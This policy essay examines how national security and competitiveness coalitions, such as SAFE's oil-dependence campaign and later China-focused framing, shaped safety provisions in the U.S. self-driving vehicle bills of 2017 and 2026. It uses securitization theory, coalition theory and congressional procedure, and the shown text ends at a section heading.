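# How national security and industrial policy coalitions reshape AI safety regulation

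## How security arguments enter safety regulation

Governments regulate cars, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), through safety provisions, which are clauses that require someone to prevent, test for, report or answer for harm. Since about 2015, supporters of autonomous vehicles (AVs), whose automated systems do all the driving at least under set conditions, have argued that deploying them faster would serve national security, energy security or competition with China. Supporters of AI later made similar arguments. These arguments have brought retired military officers, manufacturers, technology firms, unions and safety advocates into shifting alliances. A security coalition is an alliance of this kind, whose members want different things but back the same policy with a national security or competitiveness argument.

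The effect of national security and industrial policy coalitions on safety provisions is hard to predict. A security argument can be a reason to lift a testing requirement that slows a domestic manufacturer or to impose one on a foreign supplier. Working out which happened in a given case, and whether the security argument caused it, requires some political theory and a fair amount of knowledge of congressional procedure.

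### Naming a threat

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to a nation's survival or security, so that unusual measures seem justified. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Ole Wæver sketched it in a 1989 working paper, and Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Wæver borrowed the notion of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action rather than describing one, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. In Wæver's view, a leader who calls something a security threat likewise changes what the government may do about it.

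Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*, describes a securitizing move as a speaker, such as a minister, agency, lobbyist or pressure group, telling an audience that some development threatens the survival of something the audience values, such as the state or its citizens. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures the speaker wants. The government can then act outside normal political procedure. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists the conditions that Buzan and Wæver thought would help a move succeed: the speaker uses the language of survival and urgency, holds a position of authority with the audience, and points to a threat whose features make the claim easier to believe.

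Baele and Thomson use Covid-19 as their worked example. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were "at war". This language presented the virus as the threat and the nation as the thing to protect, and leaders who used it went on to impose curfews and lockdowns. Critics called for more parliamentary scrutiny, and Sweden resisted the war language. The example also shows that securitizing a threat does not necessarily mean exaggerating it, since the virus was dangerous whatever Macron called it. Buzan and his co-authors still thought securitization was generally bad because it leaves less room for political disagreement, and they preferred issues to return to ordinary bargaining. Later scholars have argued that a real emergency can justify it.

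Mahmood (2026) calls AI "no ordinary consumer product" and new model releases "national security events" in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. This is close to a textbook securitizing move, because it takes AI out of the category where product-safety law normally applies and treats it as a matter of national security.

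In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts on AI and found two patterns of security language. Threat-based texts identify an adversary and justify exceptional measures, while risk-based texts describe diffuse hazards and justify precautions, such as safety margins. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Twenty-five hand-picked texts cannot measure opinion across a government, but they do show why the word "security" alone predicts little about a safety provision, since it can support arguments for speed against an adversary or for testing against a hazard.

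Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government worried about Chinese theft might make AI companies guard their models better, which would also keep the models from criminals. They add that some safety duties need no security argument. Biden's executive order, for example, required developers of large models to report on training and test results, and similar duties are routine in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

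### Security, industry and competitiveness

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen domestic industries through subsidies, permits, procurement, trade barriers or lighter rules. Securitization is a way of arguing rather than a kind of measure, so the two can occur together or separately. A government can subsidize battery factories to create jobs in a poor region without citing a security threat.

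Competitiveness talk is harder to separate from securitization. A senator who warns that a rule will cost American carmakers sales abroad is talking about prosperity, and the natural reply is to weigh the lost sales against the injuries the rule would prevent. If the same senator warns that the rule will leave the country dependent on an adversary in wartime, the subject is survival, and weighing that danger against injuries begins to look irresponsible. Speakers slide from one claim to the other, and the phrase "competition with China" covers both. Their opponents notice this. Mark Dalton, for example, calls one bill "Industrial Policy Dressed as National Security" in the title of an April 2026 analysis listed on the R Street Institute's *AI Security* page. A workable test is to ask what the speaker says the country would lose, and whether the speaker uses that loss to justify going beyond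 normal procedure.

### Why unlike groups ally

Odd alliances may form because their members are more alike than they seem. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s (Weible and Nohrstedt 2012). Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* reproduces a definition of an advocacy coalition as people in different positions (officials, interest group leaders, researchers) who share basic values, causal assumptions and perceptions of the problem, and who coordinate their activity over time. Their core beliefs hold them together even if they disagree on secondary matters, such as which policy instrument to use.

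Researchers still disagree on whether coalition members must share core beliefs, according to a paper from the International Public Policy Association, and some emphasize common interests, trust and resources. Ingold, Wiget and colleagues observe in *New issues on the agenda* that Sabatier's framework was made for mature policy fields, and ask whether its ranking of beliefs holds where an issue has only just reached the agenda. This is a problem for AI, because people who first encountered the topic two years ago may not have settled beliefs to share.

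*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, gave a less flattering explanation. Baptists lobby on moral grounds for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they close legal competitors. Regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. The groups need not share a belief or even speak to each other. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best when the "solution" to a broad public concern happens to move money toward a particular group.

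Yandle wrote about rules that restrict, but the pattern also fits the removal of rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies it to deregulation and finds that the kind of "Baptist" argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. National security can serve as the Baptist argument. Calling a retired general a Baptist in this sense does not imply that he is insincere, since Yandle's Baptists believe what they say.

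The two explanations predict different behavior when a bill's terms change. If an amendment removes the public benefit but keeps the commercial one, a coalition based on shared belief should split or protest, while bootleggers should keep lobbying as before.

### How a bill becomes law, and how others ride on it

Coalitions have to work through Congress, where a clause can be changed at many points. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route. A new bill goes to the committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, members vote on amendments at a meeting called a markup, and a majority can then send the bill to the full chamber. In the House of Representatives, majority-party leaders largely control what comes to a vote. In the Senate, opponents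 can delay a final vote until three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, agree to end debate.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. They either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that negotiates a compromise. Each chamber then votes on that compromise without amending it. Grossman (2012) argues in *Tricameral Legislating* that conference committees have become lawmakers in their own right by adding provisions that neither chamber passed and removing provisions that both did. A safety provision that both chambers passed can therefore be missing from the final law.

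Many bills never reach the floor, so legislators prize must-pass bills, which Congress is expected to pass every year or by a deadline. The leading example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, counted 59 consecutive years in which Congress had passed a defense authorization. Legislators attach unrelated measures, known as riders, because opponents of a rider may have to vote against the whole defense bill to defeat it. House rules require amendments to stay on a bill's subject, but leaders can waive the requirement, and the Senate mostly has none. Roll Call's *NDAA a magnet for far-reaching amendments* (2022) found provisions on crack cocaine, rabies, free tampons and the Grand Canyon in the House's version for fiscal 2023.

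In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) searched for "hitchhiker" bills, which become law as provisions of other bills. They found that more Senate bills are enacted inside House laws than on their own. AI measures now compete for places in bills such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In December 2025 the technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich told Bloomberg Government that the NDAA was "the last train leaving the station" (*Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride*, 2025).

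### When federal law displaces state law

Much of the fighting over safety provisions concerns whether states or the federal government may write them. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer that it meant to. A federal ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules, while a federal floor allows them to. The Clean Water Act sets a floor, ChangeLab Solutions explains, so states may allow less pollution than the federal standard permits but not more.

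*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) quotes the vehicle safety statute, under which a state may regulate an aspect of performance covered by a federal standard in effect only with an identical standard. Where no federal standard exists, this clause leaves the state free to set its own. A moratorium, which bars states from passing or enforcing certain laws for a set number of years, need not depend on a federal standard being in effect, so it can displace state rules without replacing them.

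Statutes often include a savings clause, which protects some state law from preemption. The clause in the federal vehicle safety statute allows lawsuits under judge-made common law even against manufacturers that meet federal standards. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted an injured person's claims by implication, even though it read the statute's text as leaving those claims intact. Supporters of preemption want uniform national rules and expert federal regulators. Opponents value state experiments, accountability to local voters and compensation for people whom federal rules fail to protect.

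### What can happen to a safety provision

Seven labels cover the possible fates of a clause. The examples all concern an imaginary duty on AV makers to report crashes.

| Label | What happens to the duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | It survives unchanged | Makers report every injury crash, as first drafted |
| Strengthened | It covers more, or carries heavier penalties | Software suppliers must report too |
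| Weakened | It survives with less force | Makers report yearly instead of within days |
| Narrowed to security threats | It covers only dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or foreign control | Makers report only crashes that follow a hack |
| Delayed | It starts later, or stops for a time | Reporting begins in three years |
| Dropped | It disappears | The final text has no reporting duty |
| Newly added | It appears where there was none | Negotiators write in a duty that no draft contained |

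Each label compares a clause with a baseline, which is the first published draft for a bill and the text before the dispute for an existing rule. A clause can have two labels, for instance if Congress both weakens and delays it. A state law counts as dropped if a permanent federal ceiling overrides it, even though it remains on the state's books, and as delayed if a moratorium with an end date blocks it. If a preemption bill fails, the state provisions it threatened count as kept.

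### Did the security argument cause it?

Suppose a conference committee drops a bill's crash-reporting duty in a month when every sponsor is talking about China. The timing does not show that security arguments caused the change. Manufacturers may have objected to the cost, a committee chair may have disliked the clause for years, or party leaders may have traded it for a vote on something else. Must-pass bills make the cause even harder to identify. A rider on the National Defense Authorization Act may become law because the act does, and anyone who hopes to attach one has a reason to describe it in security terms, whether or not those terms persuade anybody.

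Dated drafts are the best place to start when checking whether a security argument removed a clause. If the clause was gone before anyone made the argument, the argument did not remove it. If the clause was still there, and the next draft replaced it with a narrower duty limited to foreign threats, the new wording is evidence that the argument had an effect. *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2018) shows that software can help trace bills into other laws, but the work did not yet cover cases where only part of a bill survived, so tracing a single clause still requires reading the drafts by hand.

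Legislators' stated reasons are limited evidence of their motives. Committee reports and floor speeches record what legislators were willing to say in public, and in a Baptists-and-bootleggers alliance one would expect them to give the respectable reason whatever their motive. A statement is stronger evidence when it could hurt the speaker politically, as when a legislator breaks with an old ally and names security as the reason. Selection can also bias the evidence, because a researcher who collects only speeches about security will overestimate how common security arguments are. Baele and Thomson complain that securitization researchers almost never explain how they chose the speeches they analyze.

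Votes can show whether an audience accepted a security argument. Stritzel objects that in practice it is often unclear which audience matters or when it has been persuaded. Recorded votes in Congress make this somewhat easier to tell, since they show who switched sides between versions of a bill. But many votes are by voice, and the decisive audience may be a few negotiators who never vote on the clause separately.

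The remaining check is to compare the bill with a similar one that nobody defended on security grounds. If legislators weakened the same kind of duty in that bill too, the security argument probably added little. If they kept the duty there and weakened it only where sponsors invoked a foreign threat, the evidence that the argument caused the change is much stronger, but still not conclusive, because two bills rarely have the same sponsors, majority and lobbying.

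## Oil dependence, military convoys and the first self-driving car bills

The first security coalition for self-driving cars formed out of concern about oil dependence. Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), a Washington advocacy group that wants the United States to burn less oil, decided in the mid-2010s that driverless cars would help. In 2006 SAFE had formed the Energy Security Leadership Council with Frederick Smith, the founder of FedEx, and General P.X. Kelley, a retired commandant of the Marine Corps. General James Conway, another retired commandant, later co-chaired the council with Smith. In October 2015 SAFE (2015) announced an Autonomous Vehicle Task Force of experts to help it plan for widespread use of the technology.

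The council's own plan followed in May 2016. SAFE's *A National Strategy for Energy Security* (2016) lists 32 council members, just under half of them retired generals and admirals. Several others ran, or had run, companies that buy a lot of fuel, such as Southwest Airlines, Royal Caribbean and Waste Management. One ran Florida Power & Light, a utility that would gain customers if cars switched to electricity. The plan also asked Congress to allow twin truck trailers of 33 feet instead of 28, a change FedEx had wanted for years. These business interests don't show that the concern about oil was insincere, and Smith had campaigned on it for a decade. But the council included both of Yandle's groups, the bootleggers and the Baptists, and Smith may have belonged to both.

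SAFE had four main proposals for self-driving cars. First, federal rules would preempt state ones. Second, the government would raise the limit on exemptions, which let manufacturers sell some vehicles that do not meet every federal safety standard. The limit would go from 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer to at least 10,000, plus about 500 that each state could approve for itself. Third, manufacturers would keep certifying their own compliance without continuous government surveillance. Fourth, the federal government would study replacing some lawsuits with a no-fault compensation fund, modeled on the one for vaccine injuries. SAFE pointed out that several states were considering requiring around $5 million of insurance per test vehicle, which would come to $10 billion for a fleet of 2,000.

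Autoblog wrote in its report on the campaign that a link between self-driving cars and national security "may sound like a stretch", and the argument connecting them does involve several steps.

### From automation to less oil

SAFE started from American transportation's dependence on oil, which supplied 92% of its energy. Imports had fallen from 60% of supply in 2005 to 26% in 2014 as American companies pumped more oil from shale, so SAFE focused on the danger of price shocks instead. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and state oil companies could still push prices up or down, and a price shock would hurt American drivers wherever the oil came from.

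Automation alone does not fix this, and SAFE admitted as much, writing that the technology "does not intrinsically reduce petroleum usage". Its argument was that automation would set off other changes:

1. A taxi without a driver is cheap to run, so many households would give up a car and summon a shared one. In SAFE's model each shared vehicle replaces about ten private cars.
2. A shared car covers far more miles, which favors electric power. Suppose an electric car costs $5,000 more to buy and 10 cents less per mile to run. It pays for itself after 50,000 miles. A private car driven 30 miles a day needs more than four and a half years to get there, while SAFE expected a shared car to take several months.
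3. As electric cars replace gasoline cars, the country burns less oil. SAFE's model had transportation oil use falling from over 11 million barrels a day to under 4 million by 2040, even with 30% more road travel.
4. With less oil in the economy, a price shock does less damage, and the government has more freedom in foreign policy. SAFE simulated an 18-month supply disruption in 2035. On the existing path, output shrank for seven quarters in a row. With oil's share of transportation cut to half, output dipped slightly for two.

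SAFE also cited a RAND Corporation estimate that the military spent between $67.5 billion and $83 billion a year protecting oil routes and infrastructure. This spending gave the retired officers a direct interest in oil dependence.

This is a fairly mild case of securitization. SAFE described a threat to the economy and foreign policy, but it wanted Congress to respond with ordinary legislation passed in the usual way, and nobody on the council asked for emergency powers over car regulation.

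### Testing the chain

Even if automation makes cars more efficient, extra driving can cancel the fuel savings, because total fuel use equals miles driven multiplied by fuel used per mile. If automation cuts fuel per mile by 20% but raises miles driven by 40%, total fuel use rises by 12% (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12).

The same calculation applies to SAFE's own forecast. With 30% more miles, fuel per mile must fall by 23% just to keep oil use level. To get from 11 million barrels a day to 4 million, oil per mile must fall by roughly 72%. Smoother driving and lighter cars will not achieve that. Nearly the whole saving depends on the second step of the chain, the switch to electric cars, and SAFE's model assumed that government policies would support that switch. The model reached SAFE's goal of cutting oil's share of transportation miles to half in 2035 with automation and in 2040 without it. In SAFE's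 model, then, self-driving cars sped up by five years a change that subsidies, research and charging stations would have brought about anyway.

*Help or hindrance* (Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby, 2016), which SAFE cited in its plan, is the best independent check from the period. It lists the ways automation could change energy use, estimates a range for each from earlier studies and new calculations, and multiplies the effects together. Cars that drive themselves economically might use up to 20% less energy. If every traveler could summon a car of the right size for the trip, including new single-seaters, energy per mile might fall by as much as 45%. Faster highway driving, however, could increase energy use by 7% to 22%.

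Their estimate of extra travel shows why the result is so uncertain. They put the full cost of driving a car at 71.9 cents per kilometer, of which 31.1 cents is the value of the driver's own time. Someone who can work or sleep in the car loses less of that time. If the time cost halves and nothing else changes, a kilometer becomes about 22% cheaper. Wadud and his co-authors then turned lower costs into more travel with an elasticity, a number for how strongly demand responds to price:

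new travel = old travel × (new cost ÷ old cost)^elasticity

One published range for the long-run elasticity is −1 to −2. At −1, the 22% saving leads to about 28% more travel, and at −2 to about 63% more. Allowing for other costs as well, Wadud and colleagues estimated increases from 4% for low levels of automation to around 60% for full automation.

They combined these effects into four scenarios. In the best, road transport uses about 45% less energy, and in the second, 9% less. In the third, the gains and losses cancel out. In the worst, which they considered highly unlikely, energy use more than doubles. "We're not sure which way it will go," Paul Leiby told his employer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

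This does not refute SAFE, because Wadud and his co-authors did not quantify the switch to electric cars. They thought automation might well encourage it, partly for SAFE's reason that heavily used cars repay a high purchase price, and partly because a short range matters less when a car can go and charge itself. But their work does undermine the policy SAFE drew from the chain, which was that the government should first remove obstacles to full automation. They found that partial automation could deliver many of the savings, while the big risks of extra travel came with full automation. They suggested that policymakers might put less effort into accelerating full automation and more into steering it toward useful ends.

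SAFE also had evidence from February 2017 that 80% of self-driving models at the time used an alternative-fuel drivetrain. This supports its case but is a weak basis for a forecast, because the vehicles were mostly prototypes and small test fleets, and engineers choosing a test car do not face the same costs as a family or a taxi company.

### Driverless convoys

The many retired officers involved also had material for a battlefield argument. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The goal did not cover supply trucks, and the military came nowhere near meeting it, but it did encourage research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the Pentagon, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert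 in March 2004. The best entry covered less than 8 miles of a course of about 142. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. DARPA added traffic and intersections in its 2007 Urban Challenge, and Google later hired several of the engineers for its self-driving car project.

Supply convoys became a target during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army Environmental Policy Institute, in *Sustain the Mission Project* (2009), counted more than 3,000 soldiers and contractors killed or wounded in attacks on fuel and water convoys there between 2003 and 2007. For 2007 it estimated about one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 38 in Iraq. An army can reduce these casualties by taking people out of the trucks, or by using less fuel so that it needs fewer trucks.

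In 2014 the Army tested a convoy of driverless trucks with Lockheed Martin at Fort Hood, Texas. Its later Leader-Follower program put soldiers in the first truck and had unmanned trucks follow it. By 2024 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, were paying companies to fit self-driving equipment to existing supply trucks. These trucks were still prototypes, and soldiers still drove the Army's ordinary convoys.

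This history is a weak argument for friendlier civilian rules. Federal safety standards do not cover vehicles that manufacturers build for the armed forces to military specifications, so the Army needed no exemption from them and no protection from state car regulators. Friendlier rules could help the Army only indirectly, by supporting a large civilian market that would pay for better sensors and software, which the Army could then buy. That is plausible, though a truck on a mapped American highway faces different problems from one on a damaged road where people are trying to destroy it.

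SAFE based the recommendations on self-driving vehicles summarized in its 2016 plan on oil, access for people who cannot drive, and safety, without making even the indirect argument. It came closest in a separate recommendation on the Pentagon's fuel purchases, where it applied the convoy argument to fuel, saying that energy systems that "reduce exposure to enemy combatants" could justify higher costs. The joint statements that SAFE signed in June and July 2017 do not mention convoys either. Retired officers may have told convoy stories to legislators in private meetings, which seldom leave a public record. But the public documents support only the claim that military research helped create the technology and retired officers lent their standing to an argument about oil.

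### What the allies wanted

In June 2017, while a House subcommittee was considering draft bills on self-driving cars, SAFE and six other groups sent it a joint letter, SAFE's *Statement for the Record* (2017). The other groups were the National Federation of the Blind, the National Association of the Deaf, the National Cued Speech Association, Paralyzed Veterans of America, Segs4Vets (which gives Segways to severely injured veterans) and the 60 Plus Association, a conservative seniors' group.

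Most of these groups signed the letter because a blind person cannot use a self-driving car if state law requires a licensed driver in it. The signers wanted federal preemption to cover more than vehicle design, so that states could not keep such a requirement. They asked for exemptions that would let companies build vehicles around passengers with disabilities instead of adapting ordinary cars. They also wanted formal advisory committees with seats for disabled and older people, and warned that badly designed vehicles could create new barriers, for example for deaf passengers. The letter presents the national security argument as SAFE's own view, in a sentence that begins "For SAFE".

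Two weeks later the Coalition for Future Mobility (2017) wrote to every member of Congress. Five of the seven June signers signed again, but Paralyzed Veterans of America and the National Association of the Deaf did not. The new signers were industry groups. The Auto Alliance represented 12 carmakers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, and Global Automakers represented Honda, Hyundai, Nissan and others. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association represented parts suppliers, and the Alliance for Transportation Innovation represented technology developers.

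The requests changed with the membership. The July letter made three: clear federal and state roles, new federal safety standards written with automation in mind, and exemptions for more vehicles, for longer and on more grounds. It dropped the advisory committees and the explicit request to stop states from requiring a licensed driver, though a broad reading of the first item could include the latter. National security was no longer part of the argument and appeared only in the closing paragraph that describes what SAFE does. The signers wrote instead about saving lives, congestion, fuel and carbon emissions, mobility and, in a brief competitiveness argument, keeping the United States in the lead in transportation technology.

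This was a security coalition in a loose sense. One member made the security argument and the others tolerated it. They all wanted the same set of clauses in a bill, and the National Federation of the Blind could support those clauses without having a view on OPEC. The alliance therefore fits Yandle's account better than the advocacy coalition framework, which expects partners to share basic beliefs about the problem.

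However, SAFE also campaigned against bills in Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Tennessee and other states that would have allowed only vehicle manufacturers to test self-driving cars. It said these bills would "crush competition" and keep technology companies out. An organization working only for established carmakers would have had no reason to object, so SAFE was not simply a front for the car industry.

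### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017

Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, was the lead sponsor of the House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, the center of the American car industry, was one of its main supporters. Steptoe's *House Bill Encourages Autonomous Vehicle Tech and Defines Federal Government's Role* notes that the bill left out tractor-trailers, buses and other large commercial vehicles. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, had lobbied for this exclusion. It fits poorly with both security arguments, because heavy trucks made up 4% of American vehicles but used about 22% of the country's oil, according to SAFE, and they are also the civilian vehicles most like the Army's supply trucks.

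Under existing law, states could act wherever no federal standard applied, and in 2017 none covered how well a computer drives. The bill's preemption clause would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles unless their rule was identical to a federal one. This ban would have applied even before federal regulators wrote any such rule. States would have kept their traditional powers over licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, within limits. The National Conference of State Legislatures sent two letters to the House together with groups representing governors, state highway officials and motor vehicle administrators (NCSL, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption*, 2017).

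An early House draft would have raised the annual limit on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles to 100,000 in one step, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *SELF DRIVE Act to Face House Floor Vote*. That was ten times the minimum SAFE had proposed a year earlier. The later version would have phased in the increase, allowing each manufacturer 25,000 exempt vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. Manufacturers would have to report every crash they learned of that involved an exempt vehicle, and regulators would keep a public database of those vehicles, according to the National Law Review.

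The bill also barred regulators from granting exemptions from crashworthiness standards until they had issued a new rule on safety certification and a plan for their safety priorities, according to the Republican Study Committee's *Legislative Bulletin* (2017). These standards govern how well a car protects people in a collision. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, read the delay as applying to all exemptions for self-driving cars and disliked it.

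The bill's main safety provision was a "safety assessment certification" in which developers would explain how they dealt with safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, would have had 24 months to write a rule requiring it. Until then, developers would have had to submit a simpler letter. Both were reporting requirements, and NHTSA could not have made a company wait for its approval before putting cars on the road.

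SAFE liked most of this, but when the committee released the bill, SAFE objected that it "specifically and solely" excluded low-emission vehicles from the expanded exemptions. An electric self-driving car could still have qualified on other grounds, so the exclusion would not have invalidated SAFE's reasoning. But the expanded exemption for low-emission vehicles was the clause most closely related to oil, and the drafters had left it out. If the oil argument had been persuading them, that exemption should have been among the first things they included. SAFE asked for a correction and continued to support the bill.

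In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 54-0. SAFE welcomed the result as progress toward "breaking our dependence on the unfree global oil market". It is hard to tell from a unanimous vote which argument won, because members may have supported the bill because of road deaths, jobs in Michigan, blind constituents or oil. The Congressional Record's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017) shows that Latta moved on September 6 to suspend the rules, a shortcut for uncontroversial bills that limits debate and prevents floor amendments. The House passed the bill by voice vote, so there is no list of who voted for it.

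### AV START and the Senate

The Senate's bill, AV START, had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors (U.S. Senate, *S. 1885*, 2017). The Republicans were John Thune of South Dakota, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Roy Blunt of Missouri. The Democrats were Gary Peters and Debbie Stabenow, both of Michigan. Michigan and Missouri both have large car plants. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on October 4, 2017. The House and Senate bills had the same aims but differed in the details (Congressional Research Service, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*, 2017).

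| | Law in 2017 | SELF DRIVE Act, as the House passed it | AV START, as the Senate committee approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules on vehicle performance | Allowed where no federal standard applies | Barred unless identical to a federal standard | Barred on the subjects that the safety report covers |
| Exempt vehicles per manufacturer per year | 2,500 | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 |
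| Safety report to regulators | Voluntary | Required, under a rule due within 24 months | Required, starting 90 days after enactment |

The Senate bill was stronger in the third row. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017) describes AV START as requiring developers to file a "safety evaluation report" within 90 days, without waiting for NHTSA to write a rule. But the bill linked this duty to preemption. According to the official summary of the *AV START Act* (2017), states would lose the power to regulate the subjects those reports covered, including crashworthiness and cybersecurity.

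Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, won several changes in committee. One would require manufacturers' reports to include overall figures comparing the safety of their automated vehicles with that of ordinary ones. Another would end eligibility for exemptions after ten years at the latest. The committee also agreed that regulators must check the safety of vehicles already on the road before renewing a manufacturer's exemption, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, “AV START”*. These amendments strengthened the safety provisions, and they came from bargaining by a senator who doubted the bill, not from concern about oil.

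AV START still had to pass the full Senate. Its sponsors hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but allows a single senator to stop the bill. Several Democrats blocked it, including Blumenthal and Dianne Feinstein of California. They shared many of the objections of safety groups, who said the bill would put thousands of exempt vehicles on public roads before the government had any test of whether a computer could drive. Car and Driver's *Safety Advocates Sound Alarm on AV START Act* (2018) describes a coalition of about 70 safety groups and other organizations that opposed the bill by July 2018.

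Trial lawyers separately objected that courts might read the preemption clause as blocking injury claims under state law. They earn their living representing people injured in crashes, so they too had both a principle and an interest at stake. Their fear was reasonable after *Geier*, in which the Supreme Court found that federal law preempted a claim the statute's text seemed to protect. They also wanted to stop companies from using the small print of a ride-hailing app to force injured passengers into private arbitration. SAFE and several of its disability and veterans' partners urged the sponsors to keep liability out of the bill, saying that it deserved its own debate and would scare off investment. The energy security group and the disability groups thus took the manufacturers' side on a question that had little to do with energy or disability.

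On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The employee who was supposed to be watching the road had been looking at a phone. The board also criticized Uber's safety management and Arizona's light supervision.

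Democratic senators had been holding the bill up before the crash, which made it harder still to defend. The crash had little to do with the fight over exemptions, because Uber's car was a modified Volvo with a steering wheel and pedals. It was more relevant to mandatory safety reports. The board eventually recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. AV START would have imposed a requirement close to that one, which senators blocked when they blocked the bill for being too weak.

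The sponsors kept making concessions. According to a Senate staff summary dated December 3, 2018, the revised *AV START Act* would have required exempt vehicles to match ordinary ones separately on overall safety, occupant protection and crash avoidance, so that a manufacturer could not make up for weak crash protection with better software. The NTSB would have advised on standards. Supporters then tried and failed to attach the bill to a must-pass year-end spending package, and it expired with that Congress in January 2019.

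In May 2019 SAFE (2019) sent the House five requests for a new bill, including preemption in "measured" language and exemptions for designs that improve fuel efficiency and fuel diversity. The exemptions would partly fix the omission SAFE had complained about in 2017. For a later Senate hearing, SAFE described a federal framework for self-driving cars as an economic and national security priority. Congress did not pass a bill, and in January 2026 Latta presented a draft of a new one, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By then, supporters were talking mainly about China.

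The coalition brought together retired officers, executives from fuel-buying companies, carmakers, suppliers, and groups representing disabled people, veterans and seniors. SAFE argued that self-driving cars would reduce dependence on oil, while its partners mostly cited mobility, safety and innovation. Both bills failed, so the state rules they threatened and the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles stayed in place, and the proposed duty to file safety reports, which senators had strengthened, never took effect. The security argument explains little of this outcome. It gave the campaign respectable sponsors, but the drafters neglected the clause most relevant to oil, and the legislation failed because of disputes over testing, state powers and lawsuits.

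## Competition with China and the self-driving vehicle bills of 2026

American legislators were already mentioning foreign competition in 2017, when SAFE's main argument for self-driving cars was still that they would reduce oil dependence. A news report on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, quotes Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who supported that year's House bill, as saying time was short "because we're in an international competition". At another House hearing in February 2020, several members named China as the reason to hurry, which techyes' *House energy commerce self driving car hearing bill 2020* describes as a new theme. The United States exported more petroleum than it imported that year, which probably made oil dependence harder to campaign on.

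The Transportation Department took up the China argument in April 2025, when Secretary Sean Duffy presented its Automated Vehicle Framework and said the country was in a race to out-innovate China. The framework aimed to keep self-driving vehicles already on the road safe, remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers", and get more of the vehicles into commercial use. NHTSA then loosened its crash-reporting order and expanded an import-only exemption program to include American-made vehicles.

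Robert Latta, the Ohio Republican behind the 2017 bill, sponsored the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390). The purpose clause in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published on February 5 lists "continued United States leadership in the global automotive and autonomous driving sector" first, ahead of road safety, mobility, accessibility and jobs. The clause does not mention oil or name China, but Latta said a federal framework would keep good jobs in America and strengthen its position "especially as we compete with China" (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). At a hearing in January, Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, said other countries were racing to "dominate this space, but America must lead" (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

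Most of these arguments are about competitiveness, since the speakers feared losing jobs, sales and influence over international standards. Dingell (2026) came closer to a securitizing move in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, warning that "foreign adversaries, including China" pull further ahead with each day of delay. She also said that bad actors and foreign competitors would exploit gaps in regulation unless oversight was strong. She treated the Chinese threat as a reason for both speed and oversight, and she voted against Latta's bill the same day.

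### One bill in three versions

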